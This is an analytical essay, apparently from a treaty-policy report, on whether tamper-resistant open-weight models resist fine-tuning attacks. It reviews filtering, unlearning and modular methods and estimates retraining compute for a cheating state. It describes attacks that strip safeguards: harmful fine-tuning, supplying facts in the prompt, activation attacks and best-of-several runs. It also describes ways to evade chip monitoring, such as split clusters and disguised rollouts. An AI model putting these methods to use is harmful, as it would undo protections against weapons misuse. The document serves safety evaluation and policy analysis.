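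The 1.5 figure casts some doubt on the tenfold claim, since O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents. But the studies differ in subject, filter and measure. Rathi and Radford tested how much fine-tuning a filtered model needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which is not the same as answering exam questions. Filtering had a real advantage in all three studies, but treaty drafters couldn't assume that it is always tenfold.

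O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands. They expect collecting good data on a dangerous subject to be harder, but that is less of an obstacle for a state with its own virologists.

### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

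Adding Circuit-Breaking to a filtered model made it resist answering correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The combination also held up better against prompts with worked examples and attacks on the model's activations, and perhaps slightly better against fine-tuning. But an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract defeated every defence in the study, including the combination.

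O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a search tool can find the dangerous facts, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This is convincing for a single fact but less so for a long project, in which someone has to know what to search for and how the pieces fit together. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that human experts search their own field better than novices do. They know of no direct test of whether large models also search a field better when they already know it. If so, filtering would still hinder a state that has all the papers.

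### Finer filters and active suppression

AI companies have begun to filter their own training data, with mixed results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pre-training data of Anthropic models. The models' score on a test of harmful abilities fell from 33.7% to 30.8% correct, a small absolute change that cut their lead over random guessing by 33%. The models kept their useful abilities.

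OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its open-weight model gpt-oss, according to a company document that Fortune (2025) quotes. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which this filtering was ineffective. They suspect that how well filtering works depends on details of the filter, which developers seldom publish.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents, which discards less useful text. A document filter has to keep or drop an entire article on farming even if only two sentences are about disease. Their classifier labels each token, and during training they either ignore the medical tokens or replace them with a blank marker. In medium-sized models, this removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering did, with less damage to the models' knowledge of biology.

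Their most striking result is a "7,000-fold slowdown", meaning that on medical text their largest token-filtered model predicted no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The figure for document filtering was about one-thirtieth. These numbers describe the models before any attack, so they don't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much computing power. Under attack, the advantage over unlearning was much smaller, at 13-fold.

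Filtering can also be combined with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) first removed the most medical fifth of their training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model slightly worse at predicting them. In a model with about a billion weights, this raised the amount of fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model on medical text by a factor of about 20, from 0.10 million to 2.09 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi stress that both quantities are small. Even the larger one is 0.01% of the pre-training data.

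### Removable modules

Every filter misses some dangerous material, and even small errors can make filtering much less effective, as Rathi and Radford found when they deliberately corrupted a few of their labels. Other methods are meant to cope with such errors by having the model learn the dangerous material in a part that the developer can delete.

The version by Shilov and colleagues reserves some neurons and attention heads in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text flagged as dangerous changes only the reserved part. The developer switches that part off during training on text known to be safe, so the rest of the model learns to work without it, and sets the reserved weights to zero before release. Dangerous text that the labels missed also tends to change mostly the reserved part, because that part already handles the subject. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning,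 the same as for their strictest data filter. The method slowed general training by about 6%.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several modules in one model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering. With half the labels missing, deletion worked better. The reduced model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model at 60% of its training, while a filtered model performed like one at 85%. But a model with the equivalent of 60% of normal training in virology still knows a substantial amount about it. Roland and colleagues also tested an attacker with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped one to recover part of what the model lost.

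Modules would let a developer publish a restricted model and keep the full one for trusted users. In a treaty, this has a drawback, because a state that developed the model or stole the module could use the full model without retraining.

Separating knowledge after the model has learned it is harder. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control (2026)* describes a method for models with many sub-networks, called "experts", only a few of which run at a time. The method moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then deletes them. Deletion alone left 30.5 to 36.6 points of the WMDP biosecurity score in the rest of the model, and a further clean-up step had to remove them.

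### How the effect changes with model size

The models in these experiments are much smaller than those a treaty would be concerned with. Before any attack, the trend with size is encouraging. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as model size increased from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found the same from 50 million to 5 billion. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can pick up from any text, while larger models also learn the specifics of a subject, which requires the data that was filtered out.

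Whether larger filtered models are also harder to retrain is less clear. Glarou and Jaggi give the millions of tokens of medical text that an attacker needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size:

| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
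| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

They changed the settings for token filtering and suppression at the largest size. With document filtering alone, the attacker needed slightly less text as the models grew, although the models' own training data grew ninefold. With suppression, the attacker needed more text as the models grew. Rathi and Radford found a trend similar to the one for document filtering alone, with larger filtered models needing less fine-tuning as a share of their pre-training.

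Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite in protein language models. These learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and researchers use them to predict how proteins behave. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on those proteins. The computing power needed for full recovery rose somewhere between thirtyfold and eightyfold from 150 million to 3 billion weights, though even the largest model cost less than $80 to restore. The share of training tokens needed rose as well. The team gave every model the same amount of training data, whereas the language-model studies gave larger models more.

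None of these studies goes beyond 7 billion weights, and leading open models have hundreds of billions. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few included in the prompt.

### Permitted science and ordinary programming

Filtering works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts found in particular documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why filtering works for biological threats but has done poorly against general tendencies such as using toxic language, which a model can do without precise knowledge.

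Knowledge of viral proteins overlaps with knowledge of other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. Its predictions about mutations in viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model on one set of measurements and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning also improved and stayed ahead, so the viral data still mattered. But a state could recover part of a forbidden ability with data that no inspector would question.

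The damage from filtering was also very uneven. Removing all viral proteins badly hurt predictions about mutations in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza. Either the model could make predictions about the influenza family from non-viral proteins, or the viral data had taught it little about that family. A test of the ability itself would reveal this difference, but a check that the developer had removed the data would not.

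In another experiment, Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families. The models became worse at predicting the sequences of those families and hardly changed on the others, so this kind of knowledge seems to depend on training on the particular family. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question how often dangerous abilities emerge from harmless data in large models.

Hacking is even harder to filter out. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skills as repairing it, and a model can learn those skills from ordinary code. Casper and colleagues give offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate.

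Roland and colleagues isolated a cybersecurity module, but its data came from research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such text. Their core model was still trained on general code. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can remove a technical literature from a model, but it does not show whether the model could still break into a computer. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when a harmful ability overlaps heavily with useful ones, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. To filter out hacking reliably, a developer might have to remove so much ordinary programming that few people would want the model.

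## How the protections hold up when tested

Tamper-resistant models usually do worse when outside researchers test them than when their developers do. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defence in outside tests lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The gap is smaller than it looks because each step processes a batch of examples. Published tests use batches of 4 to 64, so 300 steps can mean anywhere from 1,200 to 19,200 examples. Much of the remaining gap comes from what the developers measured and which attacks they tried.

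### What a test measures

A test has to measure both the attacker's effort and what the attacker gained. Training steps differ in size, so counting tokens is a fairer measure of effort than counting steps. The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models, for example, used roughly 30,000 tokens per step and about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP in total. These figures exclude failed attempts and the work of finding data and suitable training settings.

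An attacker can gain compliance, ability or both. Compliance means the model answers harmful requests instead of refusing them. Researchers often score it with StrongREJECT, in which a second model rates each answer from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. A wrong answer can still score well. Ability means the model has the dangerous knowledge or skill, which WMDP tests.

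Restoring a model's compliance with harmful requests is enough for an attacker only if the model still has the knowledge they need. The model's ability would therefore matter most for a treaty aimed at weapons, but many tests of tamper resistance measure only compliance.

A tampered model also has to remain useful. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) searched for the training settings that made each model most harmful. With no other constraint, the search cut the score of Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A model in that state may agree to every request but is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The paper's main results therefore include only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value.

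### The tamper resistance integral

Many developers test a model only before and after an attack, which hides how long the protection lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead test it every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each checkpoint they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

where safety is the share of WMDP biosecurity questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this score over the whole attack. If the attack has a length of 1, the integral is simply the average score during it.

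In an invented example with three models, two start at the level of random guessing on WMDP (safety 0.75) and end up scoring about the same as an unprotected model (safety 0.30), while their capability stays at 0.60. The third has collapsed and stays at safety 0.90 and capability 0.15.

| Invented model | Score at steps 0, 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | Integral |
|---|---|---|
| Fails after step 400 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.18 | 0.423 |
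| Fails before step 100 | 0.45, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.207 |
| Collapsed throughout | 0.135 at every step | 0.135 |

The score for the model in the top row averages 0.45 over four of the five intervals and 0.315 over the last, for an overall average of (4 × 0.45 + 0.315) / 5 = 0.423. If only the end point had been tested, this model would have scored no better than the one that failed immediately.

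Dahlgren and Muhamed applied the measure to eleven models with up to 8 billion weights, using four fine-tuning attacks. Among the versions of Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training scored 0.321, Circuit-Breaking 0.297 and TAR 0.145, the lowest of all eleven. The slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, with no tamper defence, scored 0.316. Halving the attack's batch size changed that model's score by 0.022, more than the gap between it and either latent adversarial training or Circuit-Breaking. Only TAR clearly differs from the unprotected model, and it does so because the model collapsed, with capability averaging 0.144 over the attack. Its safety score, which is an error rate, averaged 0.917. That is higher than random guessing would give, so the model probably often failed to produce a usable answer.

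The integral is flawed as a treaty standard because it rewards general capability. A model that answers 60% of the hazardous questions and 90% of the general ones correctly scores 0.36. A model that can only guess at the hazardous questions and gets 45% of the general ones right scores 0.34, although it is plainly safer to publish. A better release standard would cap hazardous ability at every checkpoint where the model is still useful.

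### The re-tests of RepNoise and TAR

In December 2024, a team from Princeton University and Google posted *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), an early and influential warning about such tests. The team re-tested two defences on the protected models that the developers had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that each developer had claimed its defence could resist.

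One defence was RepNoise, an earlier method by Rosati and others, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. The developers reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat protected with RepNoise still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated this attack five times with the developers' own code and settings, but shuffled the training data. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Qi and colleagues also found that 75% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train and attack the model.

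The re-test of TAR, which Tamirisa et al. had applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured the model's ability on the WMDP biosecurity test. Tamirisa et al. had reported that two attacks of 1,000 steps left the score near 25%, the level expected from guessing, and that a third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times, and the best run of each raised the score above 60%, not far below the unprotected model's 70%. The original figures fell within the range of these runs, but each reflected only one order of the data, which had been fixed by the software fault that Tamirisa et al. later corrected. Results varied widely between runs, and an attacker can repeat an attack and keep the best result.

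Other choices by the developers also affected the results:

- **Training software.** With a widely used training program in place of the developers' own code, the attacks on both defences succeeded more consistently.
- **Training settings.** A small change that Tamirisa et al. had not tested made one attack on TAR succeed reliably.
- **Question format.** An early version of TAR scored about 25% on WMDP in the standard format and over 45% in another, before any tampering. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.
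- **Averaging.** Tamirisa et al. reported the average of 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset, and only two were of the parameter-efficient kind that breaks TAR. If 26 attacks left a score at 25% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be a reassuring 28%.

Neither defence seems to have removed what it was meant to. The TAR model regained most of its WMDP score after fine-tuning on data that should have taught it nothing about weapons, and RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that suppressed knowledge returns after training on unrelated text.

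Qi and colleagues concede that the defences may make attacks harder in some cases, and ask developers to state exactly which attacks a model resists. They compare this to the ratings given to safes, where "TL-15" means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A treaty standard written this way would need regular updates, because a cheating state could use attacks that the standard doesn't list.

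### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to compare defences under the same attacks. They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two are harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken safeguards by accident; six are harmful fine-tuning; and one alters the model's activations. For each pairing of model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within a limit on lost usefulness. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, so the results measure compliance with harmful requests.

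All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unprotected models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the developers of various defences. Of these, TAR had the lowest worst-case score, 0.12 below the unprotected model's 0.88. But before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of that loss came from failing to answer in the required format, but most came from wrong answers.

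CRL, an extension of Circuit-Breaking, kept the model useful and gave some protection against accidents. After harmless fine-tuning, the model's average score was 0.26, compared with 0.35 without protection. CRL made no difference against deliberate attacks, where the average was 0.85 with or without it.

Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models with 8 billion weights, using the developers' default settings. No defence both withstood all the attacks and kept the model useful. On two of the models, four defences, including CRL and the self-destructing method SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and deliberate attacks still brought average harmfulness to at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one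 model and had no effect on the other two.

Publishing only a base model would not solve the problem either. In the Qwen3 family, base models ended up more harmful than the assistants made from them. Among the versions with 4 billion weights, average harmfulness was 0.84 for the base model and 0.76 for the assistant. In the Llama 3 family, the assistants ended up more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers to harmful questions.

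Model size gave no protection in a smaller trial. After harmful fine-tuning on 64 examples, with 30 combinations of settings, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Neither larger model had a tamper defence, so the trial did not test whether defences work better at that size.

TamperBench gives a treaty drafter plenty of evidence about refusals but little about knowledge missing from a model, because Hossain and colleagues left out models with filtered training data. The re-tests by Qi and colleagues did not include any either. The evidence for filtering's tenfold advantage still comes from tests by the people who built the filtered models.

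### Longer attacks

An attacker who meets resistance can also keep fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. They measured compliance and general capability along the way. In all 72 runs, the model's StrongREJECT score was higher at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average.

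This test is demanding, since even a rise of 0.022 counts as failure. Comparing protected models with unprotected ones under the same attack is more informative, but most of the defences do not look much better by that measure. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six protected models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one ended at 0.528. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, about as early as it did without protection.

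The defenses held up better in some runs. The table gives results at the highest learning rate. Vaccine and VAA both train a model to keep refusing while its activations or weights change.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | General capability, release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
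| VAA, Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr-7B | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

VAA on Zephyr is the best of these results, and it held at all three learning rates. But the protected Zephyr started with a capability of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary version, so the protection made the model much less capable for its users. On Qwen3, VAA left the attacker with a model that was not much better than guessing on general questions. CTRAP was built to have that effect, but its model lost only 7 points of capability while becoming very harmful. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. They conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning but do not prevent it.

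Some attacks on protected models need no further training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports that such attacks raised the success rate, measured as compliance, on models with 1 to 8 billion weights to between 16% and 96%, from below 10% in most cases. A release standard that counted only fine-tuning steps would miss this weakness.

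### The defenders' replies

Protection did make attacks harder in some settings. Hossain and colleagues also tried a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and with only 2% harmful data, and tuned two defences against it. Booster, which trains a model to learn little from a simulated harmful step, cut the StrongREJECT score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After a full-strength fine-tuning attack, all these models scored at least 0.82. This kind of protection could help against accidents and careless users, but a state would have no reason to limit its attack to 64 steps.

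Newer defences may also do better than those in the re-tests. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which trains a model to keep refusing after simulated attacks of 300 steps. It reuses each simulated attack for many training updates, so protecting a model took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. The developers tested it mainly on Qwen2.5-1.5B, with attacks of 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, of which 200 were harmful. They measured compliance on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

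| Source of the attacker's harmful data | Harmful answers, ordinary safety training (%) | Harmful answers, PATCHER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as in PATCHER's training | 56.0 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 71.4 |

The top row is a large improvement, particularly as TAR scored 91.2% in the same test, worse than ordinary safety training. But the protection nearly disappeared when the harmful data came from Toxic-DPO, and it weakened as the attacker used more examples. A state would choose its own data and could collect plenty of it. PATCHER's results also come from its developers, as TAR's early results did.

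Developers can also combine defences. Kuo, Smith and Yadav added their own defence to TAR on Llama-3.1-8B. After harmful fine-tuning, the combined model gave harmful answers to 43.0% of requests, compared with 50.4% for TAR alone and 76.6% with no protection. Used alone, their defence did nothing against fine-tuning, so the two methods seem to work better together. But an attack that succeeds on 43% of requests still gives an attacker most of what they want, since they can rephrase a question or ask it again. TAR alone also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%.

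The methods are also new. Twelve of the fifteen defences that Zloczower and colleagues survey date from 2025 or later. Casper and colleagues identify untried approaches, such as training against a wider variety of tampering or building in tamper resistance during pre-training, but they allow that post-training methods may have fundamental limits. There is also reason to be cautious about waiting for the methods to mature. In a related field, researchers have worked for over a decade on models that resist deliberately misleading inputs, and Qi and colleagues note that slightly modified attacks still regularly break newly published defences.

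## Whether the added cost would stop or expose a cheating state

Most defences only delay a determined attacker, so treaty drafters need to know how long they would delay a state with hidden chips. Today's best protection would barely delay a state with several thousand chips. If the state had only a few dozen, a much stronger defence could turn about a day of retraining into months, which might be long enough for someone to discover it.

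### From training tokens to chip time

A rough estimate needs only the size of the model and the amount of text in the attack:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the gradient takes about four more. The longest attack on the Deep Ignorance models put some 300 million tokens through 7 billion weights:

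6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

The attack uses about one eight-hundredth of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft starts to require reports. Scher and colleagues assume that 16 H100s run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that speed the attack takes 13 minutes.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers, and theirs was the largest in distinct examples, in steps, and in steps multiplied by batch size. But the length of the attack is only a proxy for the circumvention cost, which could be lower or higher.

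The same calculation for larger models assumes that the attacker needs the same number of tokens whatever the model's size, which nobody has proved. The last two columns show how many times more retraining a model would have to withstand for the attacker's work to reach the draft's thresholds.

| Model | FLOP for 300 million tokens | Time on 16 H100s | Increase needed to reach 10^22 FLOP | Increase needed to reach 10^23 FLOP |
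|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 1.3 × 10^19 | 13 minutes | 800-fold | 8,000-fold |
| 70 billion weights | 1.3 × 10^20 | 2.2 hours | 80-fold | 800-fold |
| 1 trillion weights | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1.3 days | 5.6-fold | 56-fold |

These figures are for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those. If a trillion-weight model used 50 billion weights per token, the attack would take about an hour and a half.

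Memory may be a tighter limit than computing power. Ordinary training of a trillion-weight model, dense or not, takes roughly 10 to 20 terabytes of memory for weights and running averages, while 16 H100s with 80 gigabytes each hold only 1.3 terabytes. A state would need 125 to 250 H100s, unless it trained more slowly by moving data in and out of ordinary memory or used parameter-efficient fine-tuning on a compressed copy of the model.

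The thresholds also matter legally. Retraining currently takes too little computation to break any rule on computing power, even in a declared data centre, so other parties could object only to the forbidden ability itself. If protection raised the requirement above 10^22 FLOP, secret retraining would be a violation whatever its purpose, and a leaked training log might be enough to prove it. Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ban on large post-training runs would apply.

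A 5.6-fold improvement seems achievable for a trillion-weight model. The model would have to withstand training on about 1.7 billion tokens. The documents O'Brien and colleagues used contain about 150 million tokens, so the attacker would have to train on them about eleven times or find more documents.

### Falling costs and the price of starting over

*Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a 2026 forum essay on open models and biological weapons, estimates that undoing the best available protection, data filtering in a model with 7 billion weights, would cost about $200. If each chip cost $5 an hour to rent, the ideal 13-minute run would cost less than $20, so the estimate leaves room for slow software and several failed attempts. The essay is about small groups with budgets of around $10,000 and does not consider states.

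The essay's main argument is that any such barrier shrinks with time. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance roughly threefold. Together, these divide the cost by 4.2 a year, or 74 over three years. If only hardware improves, the three-year factor is 2.7. To stay out of reach of a $10,000 budget for three years, protection would have to cost about $740,000 to undo today, or $27,000 if only hardware improves. Filtering costs $200 to undo, which is too little by a factor of 3,700 or 140. The essay cautions that the higher estimate is unreliable because algorithms tend to improve in jumps.

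A treaty would change this calculation in the defender's favour. The MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms and requires monitoring of chip production, so both trends should slow. Cheaper chips do not affect a threshold counted in FLOP, though they make a hidden cluster easier to afford. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year despite the restrictions, and applied to fine-tuning, a defence that made retraining take ten times the threshold compute would lose that margin in about two years.

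The cost of retraining also has a ceiling, because nobody would spend more on breaking a protected model than on training an equivalent one from scratch. The essay suggests that the real ceiling may be lower, since fine-tuning needs only the material relevant to the misuse. Its example is Evo 2, a DNA sequence model with 40 billion weights, which cost around $10 million to train. At the fast rate, the cost of training such a model would fall below $100,000 in about four years. Hardware progress alone would take more than a decade to lower it that far.

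Protecting small models can't do much against a state, however good the method becomes, because the state could train its own from scratch. Pre-training a Deep Ignorance model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 17 days on 16 H100s, so no defence could force a state to use 10^23 FLOP. Even to raise the compute needed for retraining to 10^22 FLOP, a defence would have to withstand retraining on 240 billion tokens, more than two-fifths of the number used in pre-training.

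Large models have more room below their ceiling, but whether protection grows with size is uncertain. The essay describes the relationship with a power law:

C = C₀ × (N / N₀)^k

C₀ is the cost of breaking a model with N₀ weights, and C is the cost for a model with N weights. The value of k is 1 if the attacker needs the same number of tokens for every model, and higher if larger models need more. The essay gives reasons to worry that k is lower, because larger models learn from fewer examples and are better at working out missing knowledge from related subjects. If breaking a 7-billion-weight model costs $200, k would have to exceed 2 for a 70-billion-weight model to resist an attacker with $10,000 for three years, even if hardware progress were the only thing lowering the cost.

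When the essay appeared, its author knew of no published measurements. Some now exist, and comparing the smallest and largest models in each gives a rough value of k. The last column uses this value to extrapolate from 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP at 7 billion weights to a trillion-weight model.

| Study and method | Largest model | k | FLOP at 1 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, document filtering | 1 billion | 0.9 | 1 × 10^21 |
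| Glarou and Jaggi, token filtering | 1 billion | 1.2 | 4 × 10^21 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering with suppression | 1 billion | 1.8 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 3 billion | 1.1 to 1.5 | 4 × 10^21 to 2 × 10^22 |

Retraining would cross the 10^22 line if k were above 1.35 and the 10^23 line if it were above 1.8. Suppression and the upper end of the protein range would reach the 10^22 line, but plain document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, would fall far short of it. These estimates extrapolate very far from small models and mix results on medicine, viral proteins and biological threats. Glarou and Jaggi also changed their settings at the largest model size. Still, the estimates give a treaty body something specific to measure before it relies on the condition.

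### How many chips a state could hide

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed plan for a deal between the United States and China. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and put their chips under mutual inspection. At the optimistic end of the group's 80% range, 0.1% of the world's computing power would stay unmonitored. In the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, reports in *Introducing Plan A* that the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips.

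Other estimates are less favourable. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* allows for the possibility that 5% of a developer's computing power is in secret data centres. It cites a median error of about 15% in intelligence agencies' past counts of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads, though it says chips would probably be easier to count than missiles.

Smuggling into China also gives some evidence of how well chips evade existing controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and press reports alone point to nearly 300,000. The smugglers were evading American export controls, which is easier than evading inspectors inside the country. But the trade shows that sales records can miss chips on this scale, and even 1% of the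 median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents.

The next table shows what different numbers of hidden chips could do at the draft's assumed speed, ignoring the memory problem. The last column gives the time they would need to match the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1.

| Hidden H100s | Tested attack on a dense trillion-weight model | Same attack, 100 times longer | Training at DeepSeek-R1's scale from scratch |
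|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.3 days | 131 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 5 hours | 21 days | 1.3 years |
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 2 days | 47 days |
| 200,000 | 9 seconds | 15 minutes | 5.6 hours |

The bottom row, a stock of 200,000 chips, corresponds to 0.1% of the 2029 total. In practice, nobody could spread a fine-tuning run over that many chips, so the row's times are best read as shares of the stock's capacity. Even a run that needed a hundred times as much compute would use only a quarter of an hour of the whole stock's time. If covert stocks are anywhere near the size these estimates suggest, the added compute alone will not stop a state from cheating.

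The condition could do more against a state with fewer than about a thousand hidden chips. Such a state can easily fine-tune an open model but would struggle to train a comparable one. The condition would also help make up for the limits of inspection, because inspectors would have the most trouble finding clusters of this size.

That range is wider for more capable open models. If a model had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, a state with 1,000 hidden chips would need over three years to match it from scratch, and one with 10,000 would need about four months. The condition is therefore most useful for very capable models, which a state with a mid-sized hidden stock of chips couldn't replace.

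### Strain on a small stock

A covert programme rarely succeeds on its first attempt. Trying 40 combinations of training settings, as TamperBench did, would take 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP on a dense model with a trillion weights, or 53 days on 16 H100s. The whole search may count as one training run under the MIRI draft, because its definition includes large searches over training settings. The search would then exceed the reporting threshold even though each run stays below it.

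But a state can shorten the search by trying settings on short runs or on a smaller model first. It can also spread the search over 40 separate sets of 16 chips, which would cost around $20 million at 2025 prices. Each run is independent, so the sets need not be connected, and each could stay within the size that the draft leaves unmonitored. The draft forbids states to split up clusters or use small ones for banned training, but other parties would have to detect the violation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, which would double the times for a single undeclared cluster.

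A state could also run part of the training on its declared chips. In reinforcement learning, most of the computation goes into the model's attempts at tasks, and only a small part into updating the weights. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that runs the attempts on monitored servers, disguised as ordinary use, and computes the updates in secret. Monitors would recompute a sample of the outputs, but in current prototypes about 1% can differ for innocent reasons, and the developer could send out its most useful attempts within that margin.

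The scheme is fairly elaborate, and better checks would block it. The post suggests verifying that declared work accounts for more than 95% of a server's computation, or wiping the server's memory every few minutes. Without such checks, the number of chips a state has hidden is a poor measure of how much retraining it can do.

Audits of declared chips may not be precise enough to detect a fine-tuning run either. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log what they use their computing power for. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. That may be enough to enforce a slowdown across the industry, but 6% of a 100,000-chip data centre is 6,000 chips, far more than a fine-tuning run needs.

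### Longer projects and the risk of discovery

The added computation may do more to expose a cheating state than to use up its chip capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret project has a 2% chance of being discovered in each month it runs. A 1.3-day run then has about a 0.1% chance of discovery, and a 131-day run about 8%. A government might willingly pay for the electricity but still take that risk seriously, since the penalties in the MIRI draft range from diplomatic pressure and sanctions to direct disruption of the project.

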